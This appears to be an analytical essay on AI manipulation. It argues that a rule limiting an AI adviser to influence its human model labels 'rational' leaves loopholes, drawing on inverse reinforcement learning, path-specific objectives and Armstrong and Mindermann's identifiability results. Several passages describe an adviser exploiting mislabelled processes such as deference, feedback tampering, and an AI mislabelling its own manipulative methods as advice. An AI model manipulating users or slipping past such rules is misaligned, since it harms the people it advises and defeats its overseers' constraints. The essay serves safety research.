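# Manipulation loopholes when an AI may influence people only in ways its human model calls rational

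## Background: rational influence and models of human choice

AI systems that talk with people influence what those people believe and choose. People seek some of this influence, but some of it would count as manipulation. One proposed rule for separating the two would let a system influence a person only through the mental processes by which people respond to reasons, not through their biases.

Suppose a bank gives its customers an AI adviser that may influence them only in ways its model of human choice calls rational. A woman of 45 who keeps all her savings in cash asks it whether she should move them into a share fund. The adviser may show her what each choice has returned over thirty years and what the fund charges. It may not play on her fear of missing out. But it could also mention that most customers her age have already switched, or describe an ordinary week for a pensioner whose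 money ran out. Either remark might inform her or merely push her, and the adviser cannot follow the rule without some account of which of her responses are reasoning and which are weakness. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models already contains a similar rule, which permits "legitimate epistemic actions" such as sharing evidence and forbids persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases".

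### Human models

The account the adviser needs is part of its human model, which represents how a person's beliefs, wants and surroundings produce their choices. For the saver, the model might include a wish for a secure income at 67, a belief that shares usually lose money, and a habit of putting off anything that involves a form. From these the adviser could predict what she will do if it corrects the belief, and what she will do if it fills in the form for her.

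Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner p turns R into a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. A chess player's reward function ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Her planner turns that ranking into moves, and it includes her tendency to overlook attacks by knights. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases, so a rule that separates reasoning from bias is a rule for dividing up the planner.

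Designers rarely know a person's reward function in advance. Chess has a simple one (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), but nobody has a ready formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg (Rawat and Rust 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from behaviour. An algorithm proposes a reward function, predicts how someone with that function would act, compares the prediction with what people actually did, and adjusts the function until the two match as closely as possible. For example, if a driver regularly takes a flat road that is ten minutes slower than a hilly one, that is evidence that she minds the hill more than the extra ten minutes. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a model of route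 preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The driver's detour is evidence of her preference about hills only if she knew about the shorter road and chose sensibly between the two. So the algorithm needs some assumption about the planner before it can infer any reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) says that researchers have traditionally assumed one specific mapping from rewards to behaviour and treated it as known, and that the inference can be very brittle when the mapping is wrong.

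Models of human choice usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a single choice by making the probability of picking action a proportional to exp(β·R(a)), where R(a) is the action's reward and β, the rationality parameter, is zero or greater. When β is zero, the person is equally likely to pick any option. If two options differ in reward by 1, a person with a β of 1 picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with a β of 3 does so about 95 per cent of the time. Developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

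People often err in a consistent direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, a former philosophy student with a history of activism, and say whether she is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If four in five annotators make this choice, a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1 will assign the second answer a reward about 1.4 higher than the first (the natural logarithm of 4). Thousands more answers from the same population will only make this wrong figure more precise. Such a mismatch between the human model and real people is called misspecification, and more data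 of the same kind need not remove it.

Researchers already let a machine sort human judgements into rational and biased ones. Horter and colleagues propose having a language model estimate, for each judgement, the probability that a cognitive bias produced it. They then lower β for the suspect judgements, so that these count for little in training. They tested this on two collections of questions written to provoke biases, with the preference data arranged so that biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one. The resulting models favoured the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the correction.

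The experiment had favourable conditions, though, because both collections came with an answer key or a bias score. The researchers needed these because the labelling model tended to get some biases backwards, and they used 20 marked examples of each bias to find out where to reverse its labels. Nobody has an answer key for whether the saver's alarm at the story of the penniless pensioner is a bias. A wrong label in this experiment also spoils only some training data, whereas one in the adviser's human model changes what the adviser may do to her.

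### Manipulation as bypassing reason

The idea that a persuader should influence people only through their reasoning comes from moral philosophy. Philosophers commonly contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, and many describe manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's rational deliberation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) considers whether that description can serve as a definition and finds problems with each interpretation of it.

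The entry describes a case in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she prefers Y and his reasons haven't persuaded her. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the merits of X or threaten to withdraw his friendship. Most people would call these tactics manipulative, so a good definition should cover them.

On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without any deliberation. Hypnosis would qualify if it worked as people imagine, and so would subliminal advertising. Tonya, however, deliberates throughout. She weighs the guilt, or the prospect of a sulking friend, and gives in. None of Irving's tactics therefore counts as manipulation on this reading, and a rule built on it would let an AI adviser keep nagging its customers.

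A milder version requires only that the influence escape conscious reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers misdirection and many appeals to cognitive bias, but it still leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard for a target to miss. A teenager who begs for a new phone every evening, for example, is open about both the method and the aim.

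The loose reading treats any non-rational influence on a decision as bypassing reason. Joseph Raz wrote in this spirit that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Irving's tactics now count as manipulation, but so does a graphic smoking warning that gives smokers no new facts, which few people would call manipulative. One could reply that some manipulation is harmless and drop the word's bad connotation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this leaves a similar problem, because we would then want to know what separates harmless manipulation from the rest.

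The third reading counts an emotion as part of reason when it fits the facts. Fear of a real danger is then a proper response to evidence, and a speaker may appeal to it. But this reading requires a way to tell apt emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was meant to answer. The bank's adviser would be allowed to frighten the saver about poverty as much as her situation warrants, but neither the rule nor the definition behind it specifies how much that is.

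The idea that manipulation is hostile to reason may still be true, and the entry itself calls it plausible, even compelling. Some philosophers now attribute the fault to a failure to track reasons, and must then say which reasons matter. Others define manipulation as trickery or as pressure. The lack of a finished theory does little harm in everyday moral life, because people can argue about Irving's conduct afterwards, with the details in front of them. But a designer writing a rule for an AI system must give it a verdict on each kind of mental process before the conversation starts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make even a nudge (a subtle, non-coercive push towards a better choice) manipulative.

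### How AI researchers took up the idea

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, was an early attempt to apply the idea to AI. It drew on an earlier version of the encyclopedia entry and noted that it is unclear what counts as bypassing rational deliberation, so its definition requires only one of the competing accounts to hold. A language agent's communication is manipulative under this definition if a person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and if at least one of three things caused the response: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure from a penalty that the agent would impose. "Benefit" here means a better score on the agent's own objective. The benefit condition distinguishes influence that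 training encourages from mere error, and it avoids the question of whether a language model has intentions.

Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition is broad. It covers the smoking pictures and may also cover novels and jokes. They accept this because, with what they call a safety mindset, they would rather know of every such case, including the beneficial ones. That is a fair reason to use the definition to flag cases for a person to review, but a much weaker reason to prohibit everything it covers, because an adviser would then have to avoid the harmless and helpful cases too.

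In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) described four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation can differ, but did not settle on one definition. The dimensions are incentives (whether training rewards the system for changing people), intent (whether it does so as part of something like a plan), covertness (how unaware the person is of the attempt) and harm. They place influence that bypasses deliberation partly under covertness and partly under harm, and find it hard to assess under either. For instance, asking people whether they noticed an influence is unreliable, because users may misunderstand how a system works and its designers may not fully understand it either.

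The older formula is nevertheless still in use. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in long conversations, cites Carroll and colleagues in defining manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) starts from legitimate influence, describing rational persuasion as a process in which a person changes their mind only if the evidence withstands their own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records the same contrast but notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

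### Why designers want a rule about means

Given these problems with the means of influence, a designer might prefer to look only at results. Approval is the easiest result to measure, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains systems to obtain it. Carroll and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, a system trained this way has an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation. For example, if the adviser talks the saver into a poor fund and into feeling pleased about it, she will rate the adviser highly. Kenton and colleagues call the same danger feedback tampering and suggest that someone outside the conversation could do the rating. This helps to the extent that the outside rater can resist the words that persuaded the saver.

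Harm is a better target but is harder to measure, because judging harm requires a baseline. The person's initial state is unsuitable, since people change for good reasons, for example when they read the news. Another option is to compare the person with how they would have turned out without the system. Carroll and colleagues object that someone must then decide what the absence of the system means, and that people may drift towards polarisation even without it. A designer also could not simply forbid all deliberate influence. A program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn faster is meant to change what they believe, so the ban would rule it out.

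Another option is to count the system as successful when it helps people get what they want. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, objects that human goals are unsettled and open to manipulation, so a system could score well by changing what people want. Penalising every change of goals would not solve this, because true information also changes goals. The saver, for example, may stop wanting a cash account once she has seen what inflation does to it. Byrnes reviews the existing proposals for distinguishing good advice from manipulation and considers the problem unsolved.

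A rule about means would relieve the designer of some of these measurements. The adviser could follow it without determining whether the saver will be better off in the fund, or which version of her wants is authentic. It would have to influence her only through processes that respond to reasons, and leave the conclusion to her. The rule would also protect people's deliberation, which a tally of outcomes can miss. Changing the default on organ-donor forms can greatly increase registrations, and many people think the result is good, but Carroll and colleagues note that one could still object to such a nudge because it supersedes the person's deliberation. The designer would still check outcomes, since an honest argument can lead someone into a bad investment. But before the rule can operate, the designer has to decide whether each process in the planner counts as reasoning or bias.

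## The rule stated exactly, and the argument that it leaves a loophole

The bank's human model lists n processes in a customer's planner through which a message can change her choice, such as weighing evidence, following an expert or hurrying to meet a deadline. Each process k = 1, …, n has a label L(k), which is permitted or forbidden, and a true status T(k), which is responsive or unresponsive. The labels together form the model's rationality partition. A process is responsive if it tracks the reasons she has, and unresponsive if it can move her regardless of them. For every message a, the model estimates an effect mₖ(a), which is how much the message would change the probability of her choice through process k alone, compared with sending nothing.

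In these terms, the channel rule tells the AI to

choose the message a with the highest expected U(a), subject to mₖ(a) = 0 for every k with L(k) = forbidden,

where U is the AI's own objective, for example the bank's sales or its customers' ratings.

The true status T is not part of this instruction. The AI works from the labels and the estimates, but T determines whether the outcome is manipulation. A process is wrongly permitted if it is labelled permitted but is unresponsive, and wrongly forbidden if it is labelled forbidden but is responsive. A partition is stipulated if a designer or rule-maker chooses the labels instead of deriving them from observation.

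Taken literally, a limit of zero forbidden influence is too strict for conversation, since almost any sentence has a tone and tone has some effect. A working version would tolerate a little. This doesn't affect the argument below, which concerns influence that the labels fully permit.

### The nearest published proposals

This formulation is a reconstruction that combines a distinction between kinds of influence with a technique for making an AI disregard some routes to its goal. Anthropic's constitution draws such a distinction, and so does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which defines manipulation by its methods, such as exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information.

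*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) gave an early formal version of the technique, developed from an idea of Chris Olah's. In one example, a machine scores a point per paperclip as long as nobody presses its shutdown button. If it makes ten paperclips, people will press the button and it will score nothing. It can instead destroy the button and make nine. An ordinary maximiser destroys the button. Taylor's machine compares its options as if the state of the button were fixed, so destroying the button never beats making ten. Taylor adds that defining the channel precisely will be difficult in any practical application.

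Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the closest proposal to the channel rule in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They define delicate state as parts of the world for which it is hard to write a reward and which deliberate action can easily damage, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. They draw a causal diagram with arrows from the AI's action, through the state of the world, to its reward. The AI has an incentive to control a variable if some path runs from its action through that variable to the reward. A path-specific objective removes the incentive by cutting the path in the calculation. The AI scores each action a by the return it would earn if the delicate variables Z took the values they would have had under some default action ā. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive, because the AI optimises with a deliberately inaccurate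 causal model in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of the user.

A reader's reply to Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example of the calculation. A website suggests five posts one at a time, and the visitor leaves at the first one she doesn't click. She clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she will click on all the rest. Five cat posts earn just under one click on average and five panda posts earn two, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas. A system with a path-specific objective calculates as though her opinion of pandas did not change. The panda posts are then worth about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

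Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI that is optimal for such an objective has no incentive to control the delicate variables. The proof does not cover the incentives on the paths that remain. They also tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the platform, on the assumption that a recommender may build loyalty by giving good service. As intended, the modified systems changed preferences less than ordinary ones without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and loyalty shifted about as fast as before. But the simulation represents loyalty as a single number for each type of user, so treating loyalty as not delicate would also let a recommender benefit from loyalty that came from compulsion. Farquhar and colleagues list the choice of what counts as delicate among the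 unsolved problems and call it a complicated ethical decision.

Their method is looser than the channel rule in one respect. The channel rule forbids the modelled effect itself, whether or not the AI gains from it. Their method stops the AI from using delicate variables as a means, but the AI may still change them as a side effect. Even random recommendations altered preferences in the simulation, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if undirected influence is unlikely to do harm, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

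Cutting every path that runs through a person would avoid the need for fine labels, but it would also prevent an agent from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate, as Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) point out in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They trained agents on two small games. In a war game, a defender who is usually strong can bluff when weak, and an attacker watches what the defender does. Once the researchers cut the path from the defender's action to the attacker's decision, the defender had nothing to gain from bluffing and played honestly. In the other game, one player knows a number and scores mainly when a partner guesses it, so its whole score depends on influencing the partner. When the researchers cut the path from that player's action to the partner's decision, the player learned nothing. A bank that wants its adviser to explain things therefore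 has to leave some paths open, and it needs a label for each one.

### Wrong labels, wrong predictions and omitted routes

A human model can cause the rule to permit manipulation in three ways. One is by labeling a response as rational when it isn't. For example, the model might correctly predict that the saver will buy whichever fund the adviser recommends, whatever the fund's merits, but wrongly label that deference as rational.

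Now suppose the model rightly forbids urgency but estimates that the words "this offer ends on Friday" have no effect on a habitual procrastinator, when they actually raise her chance of buying by 0.15. The rule allows the words because their estimated effect is zero. This is a wrong prediction, and a record of how such customers react to deadlines could correct it.

The model may also omit tiredness. If the adviser finds that messages sent at eleven at night sell better, no label prevents it from using that timing, because no process on the list covers the effect. This omitted route would show up as a difference between what customers do and what the listed processes explain.

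Perfect prediction would eliminate wrong predictions and omitted routes if it covered the effect of every message through every process. Armstrong and Gorman use a mobile game to show how demanding that condition is. The game's AI matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive mace, so that the new player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. The designers tell the AI to disregard any change in how she ranks the weapons. But watching the opponent also teaches her how to use a mace, so her ranking and her know-how always change together. A model that attributes the sale to know-how therefore fits the data exactly as well as one that attributes it to the ranking. If the AI has learned the know-how model, the designers' instruction makes no difference and the AI keeps promoting the mace. That model predicts all actual sales correctly, but it is wrong about a situation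 that never occurs, in which her know-how changes and her ranking does not.

Even if the model gets those predictions right, a label can still be wrong, because the labels play no part in its predictions. If the designer swapped the labels on deference and evidence, the model would predict the same purchases from the same messages, and only the list of messages the adviser may send would change. The argument against the channel rule can therefore assume a human model that predicts people perfectly, which is the most favourable case for the rule.

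### The adviser's three messages

Suppose the bank trains its adviser to sell a share fund, and the adviser can send each customer one of three messages. The first adds a countdown timer to the offer, the second says that the bank's advisers recommend the fund, and the third shows the fund's returns and charges. Suppose also that the model's estimates are all correct, and that deference is unresponsive here because these customers would follow the recommendation just as readily if the fund were bad.

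| Message | Process | Label | True status | Rise in chance of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | Urgency | Forbidden | Unresponsive | 0.40 |
| "Our advisers recommend it" | Deference | Permitted | Unresponsive | 0.30 |
| Returns and charges | Evidence | Permitted | Responsive | 0.05 |

The rule makes the adviser send the recommendation instead of the timer. The adviser would send the evidence only if the designer also relabelled deference as irrational. Among 1,000 customers, the timer would produce 400 extra purchases, the recommendation 300 and the evidence 50. The rule thus prevents 100 of the 350 purchases that evidence alone would not have produced. An auditor who checked the adviser's messages against the partition would find no breach.

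A loophole matters only when the AI has a reason to use it, so the result depends on the numbers. If the evidence raised the chance of purchase by 0.35, the adviser would send the evidence and the wrong label would do no harm.

### The premises

The general argument has four premises: the AI gains from influencing a person's choice, only the labels restrain it, at least one process is wrongly labelled as permitted, and the AI's search for effective messages favours such processes. If all four hold, the AI will sooner or later manipulate people while obeying the rule.

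A system trained on sales gains from influencing people, and so does one trained on customers' ratings, but neither will necessarily act on that incentive. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to exploit an incentive if it has limited data or too little training, and that a system with little power over people has little to gain from changing them. Both reservations weaken as systems improve and as interactions get longer. Their example is a recommender, which cannot addict anyone in a single step but might over many.

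The premise that only labels restrain the AI looks easier to reject, but adding other safeguards would not make the channel rule itself protect the customer. A bank would presumably also require its adviser to tell the truth, and might have outside reviewers read a sample of its conversations. The truth requirement would still allow "our advisers recommend it", because that statement can be true. An additional safeguard closes the loophole only if it catches the mislabelled process by some other means, and then the protection comes from that safeguard.

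A similar difficulty affects any attempt to make an AI safe by excluding particular behaviours. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI alignment, argues that when designers block an AI's best option, the next best is often a close relative that barely escapes the prohibition. The article says this happens only if the AI is searching for whatever serves its goal and the domain is too rich for designers to check every neighbouring option. In noughts and crosses, they could forbid the centre square and verify that no other square works almost as well, but nobody could check every alternative to a forbidden sentence. The article's remedy is to list what the AI may do rather than what it may not.

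A defender of the channel rule can fairly reply that the rule already follows this advice if it permits only the processes on an approved list. Such a list keeps out processes that nobody thought of, but it doesn't protect against a wrongly approved entry, and an entry such as "deference to experts" covers a vast number of messages.

Suppose a model has 20 processes and each label has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Only a wrongly permitted process opens a loophole, so if ten of the 20 are labelled as permitted, the chance of at least one loophole is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

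The 5 per cent error rate is an illustration, and the errors are probably not independent, since designers who rely on one theory of rationality are likely to make related mistakes. In the extreme case, where the labels are either all right or all wrong, the chance of any error falls to 5 per cent, but the average number of errors is still one, because all 20 labels are wrong 5 per cent of the time. A designer could also use only five processes, which would reduce the chance of any error to 23 per cent if errors were independent and each label were as reliable as before. The labels would probably be less reliable, though, because a broad category such as "emotion" contains both fear of a real danger and panic, so any single label for it is partly wrong.

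The argument holds even if, as some philosophers would say, there is no fact about whether a mental process is rational. A designer who adopts the channel rule wants to protect people from influence that ignores their reasons, so permitting a process that allows such influence is a mistake by the designer's own standard.

It might also be possible to teach an AI the right restrictions rather than writing them all down. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether enough examples of human corrections would let an AI infer the ones people have not yet made, and whether it might learn to manipulate the human instead. The second possibility is a particular problem here because the corrections would come from people the AI can influence.

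### Why search favours the wrong labels

A few wrong labels could do more harm than they would if the AI chose among permitted processes at random, because it chooses them by their effect, and there is reason to expect the processes wrongly labeled rational to have larger effects. A process that responds to reasons can move a person only as far as her reasons support. If the fund suits the saver slightly better than cash, honest evidence will move her slightly. Deference has no such limit, since it works as well for a poor fund as for a good one.

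Suppose a model permits 100 processes, 5 of which are wrongly labelled, and predicts a strong effect for 80 per cent of those 5 but only 10 per cent of the other 95. Then the processes with strong predicted effects include 4 with wrong labels and, on average, 9.5 with right ones, so the share with wrong labels is 4 / 13.5, or about 30 per cent. An AI that looks for strong effects therefore picks a wrongly labelled process about six times as often as one that picks at random from all 100, even though the labels are the same in both cases.

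The 80 and 10 per cent are also assumptions, and they fit some situations better than others. Evidence can be extremely persuasive on its own. For example, an AI could get a person to leave a burning house just by telling her that it is on fire. The gap should be widest when an AI is promoting something that the person has little reason to do, as a bank's adviser does when selling a mediocre fund.

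Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed selection of this kind mathematically for the scores used to train chatbots. They modelled each score as true quality plus an error. In one version of their analysis, the system keeps only answers that score above a threshold, and the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality, large errors are sufficiently rare and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the selected answers keeps rising with the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (occasionally enormous) and quality is not, then the average quality of the selected answers falls back to that of answers in general, because the top scores are due to error alone.

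For the adviser's messages, the total permitted effect corresponds to the score, the part that works through reasons corresponds to V, and the part that works through mislabelled processes corresponds to X. The comparison is loose, because a change in probability cannot exceed 1 and so cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. But it shows that selecting messages for their total effect need not favour errors. If mislabelled processes added only small, unrelated effects, an adviser that searched harder would also find better evidence. Kwa and colleagues found signs of light tails in two existing reward models, though they think errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

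Errors may be even more closely associated with strong effects if the AI helps with the labelling. Byrnes observes that people who become good at changing what others want usually think of it as inspiration, counsel or charismatic leadership. An AI that wants to advance a goal but also wants not to manipulate might similarly describe its most effective methods as helpful advice. Its labelling errors would then be concentrated among the processes it most wanted to use.

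### When the argument fails

The argument does not apply to an AI with no stake in what the person chooses. An adviser that earned the same score whether the saver bought the fund or kept her cash would gain nothing from her deference. It could still mislead her by accident, or copy a salesman's habits from its training data, but it would not be searching for ways to influence her choice.

Byrnes sees much to recommend this approach, since people seem to mind influence less when nobody has designed it to produce a particular conclusion. But he rejects it for the advanced systems he is concerned with. He wants them to explain difficult and unwelcome truths, and doubts that an AI can explain something unfamiliar without caring whether the listener understands it. An AI that cares about this will adjust its explanations until the listener understands, and what people come to believe affects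 what they want. The objection is weaker for a bank, whose adviser could aim for customers who can correctly state the fund's charges and risks, and be indifferent to whether they buy. The adviser would still gain from influencing what customers believe, but it is much easier to check a customer's answers about charges than to check whether she chose wisely.

The argument also fails when the AI can search only a few options. If the adviser can only pick one of three letters that the bank's staff have written and reviewed, a wrong label can do no more damage than the worst of the three. This protection disappears once the adviser writes its own messages for each customer, which is the main reason for using a language model.

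The selection effect disappears if errors are unrelated to effect size. In the example above, if the model also predicted a strong effect for 10 per cent of the mislabelled processes, then 5 per cent of the strong ones would have wrong labels, the same share as among all 100. The adviser would still manipulate some customers, but no more often than expected from the labellers' error rate.

Designers could try to bring this about by concentrating their checks on the strongest permitted processes. In the example, reviewing about 14 of the 100 would cover 4 of the 5 errors. If reviewers caught and forbade 3 of those 4, about 10 per cent of the remaining strong processes would be wrongly labelled, down from 30. But the reviewers would need a way to tell whether a process was labelled correctly, and the most readily available evidence is a record of what customers did.

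## Why observing behaviour cannot settle which responses are rational

Suppose the bank had a complete record of what each customer did after every message and would do after any message the adviser could send. The bank could see that the saver buys whichever fund the adviser recommends, but not whether she is making a mistake, because two different explanations predict the same purchases. She may want the best return and trust the adviser too much. In that case she ignores her own reasons when she defers, and the channel rule should forbid the adviser to use her deference. Or she may mainly want to stop thinking about her pension, and following a recommendation is the quickest way to do that. Then her deference serves her reasons, and the rule should permit the adviser to use it.

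Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They assume that the AI already knows a person's policy π perfectly, so further observation cannot teach it anything, and they ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that policy. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

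Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The saver's behaviour is consistent with wanting a secure income, but also with wanting to die penniless if her planner mistakenly chooses saving as the way to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are milder. An observer cannot infer the scale of the rewards from behaviour, but this does no harm because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Other ambiguities disappear when an observer watches a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments, but this may not help with a person of unknown rationality, because her planner may err differently in each one.

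### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't exclude enough explanations of behaviour, though one might expect it to exclude ones that look contrived, such as a planner that turns a wish for poverty into prudent saving. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. For any policy π, they construct three short but absurd explanations, which they call degenerate.

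| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the saver | Her regret at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does | 0 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does | 1 |

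Regret here is the reward a person could have had minus the reward she gets. An AI that derived its labels from the greedy pair would find no biases in the saver, so it would permit influence through every process, including her panic at a countdown timer. With the anti-greedy pair, it would find that all her responses work against her and would have to forbid influence through any of them. The indifferent planner would give it no basis for labelling her responses, because a woman who wants nothing has no reasons to respond to.

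These pairs are short because two brief instructions can build each of them from the simplest pair that produces π. The first instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns the simplest pair into π. The second turns π into the degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the second instruction is to award one point for doing what π does and always take the action with the most points. If the simplest pair needed a program of a million bits and the two instructions together needed 500, a degenerate pair would need at most 1,000,500 bits.

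The same reasoning gives every explanation an opposite. For any pair (p, R), let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and its description is barely longer. So even if an AI found the right account of the saver, simplicity would give it almost no reason to prefer that account to one in which she wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

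Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code. The results hold for "reasonable" languages, in which operations like negation are short, but there is no agreed definition of reasonable. This is a small weakness, since any ordinary programming language can express a minus sign or a search for the largest number in a few characters. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the right pair, at least if planners may read the program that computes a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't solve the problem either. It would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a hybrid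 that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

The last step of the argument is much less secure. A preference for simplicity would select a degenerate pair over the right one only if the right one is noticeably more complex than the simplest pair available. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. Their main reason is that a pair that matched human judgement would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The right pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from errors and have not found one.

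One could reply that even a very complex explanation may be the simplest one available. Human behaviour comes from a large and messy brain, and the shortest program that reproduces it might already contain people's wants and errors as components. The degenerate pairs have to be constructed from the behaviour, so they would then be slightly longer than the right pair. The argument also seems to prove too much, since it would equally count against the simple laws that physicists trust. One could "explain" the history of the universe by initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing.

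The comparison with physics is imperfect, because a psychologist who could predict every possible action would still not know which actions were mistakes, whereas a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out. The extra information about mistakes must add length unless some short calculation extracts it from behaviour, and so far nobody has found one. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it. One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper called an earlier version of the assumption strong and unjustified, but expected the central claim to hold and later found the explanation in their response convincing.

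The channel rule has a problem even if the conjecture is false, because the mirror image of the right explanation is still about as short as the right explanation. A designer could exclude the mirror image by assuming that people mostly act for their own ends and not against them. She could also exclude the degenerate pairs by hand, but close variants would remain, and excluding each one would need another judgement about what people want. Such premises, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, concern what counts as a mistake or a real preference, and she cannot infer them from behaviour alone.

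### Looking inside the decision

Behaviour may fail to settle the question only because it shows too little of what a person is thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. He probably doesn't, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

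Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the reader would have to know which quantity in her brain represents her chance of winning, and nothing in the brain labels it. In practice we would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually be enough for a human observer, but only because human observers already assume a great deal about what other people are like.

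### Manipulation as regret

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to define when an AI manipulates someone. They begin with a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product. Under their definition, an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret. This seems to match the ordinary idea of manipulation quite well, because the person ends up serving her own wants badly.

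But the verdict depends on which decomposition the AI uses. Suppose the saver buys an expensive fund when the adviser shows her a countdown timer, and would otherwise have chosen a cheap one. On one account, she always wants a secure income, so the cheap fund is worth 10 to her and the expensive one 2. Her regret is 8, and the timer has led her to act against her wants. On another account, she wants a secure income except while a timer is running, when she wants the expensive fund, which is then worth 10 to her. Her regret is 0, and the adviser has merely helped her get what she wanted. With a suitable planner, each account predicts everything she does.

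Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the definition also lacks a neutral starting point. If the adviser leaves the saver to make her usual imperfect choices, she suffers some regret that it could have prevented, so leaving her alone counts as an override. If it took control of her decisions and made them perfectly according to her reward function, she would have no regret, so this would not count as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are largely what the channel rule is meant to protect.

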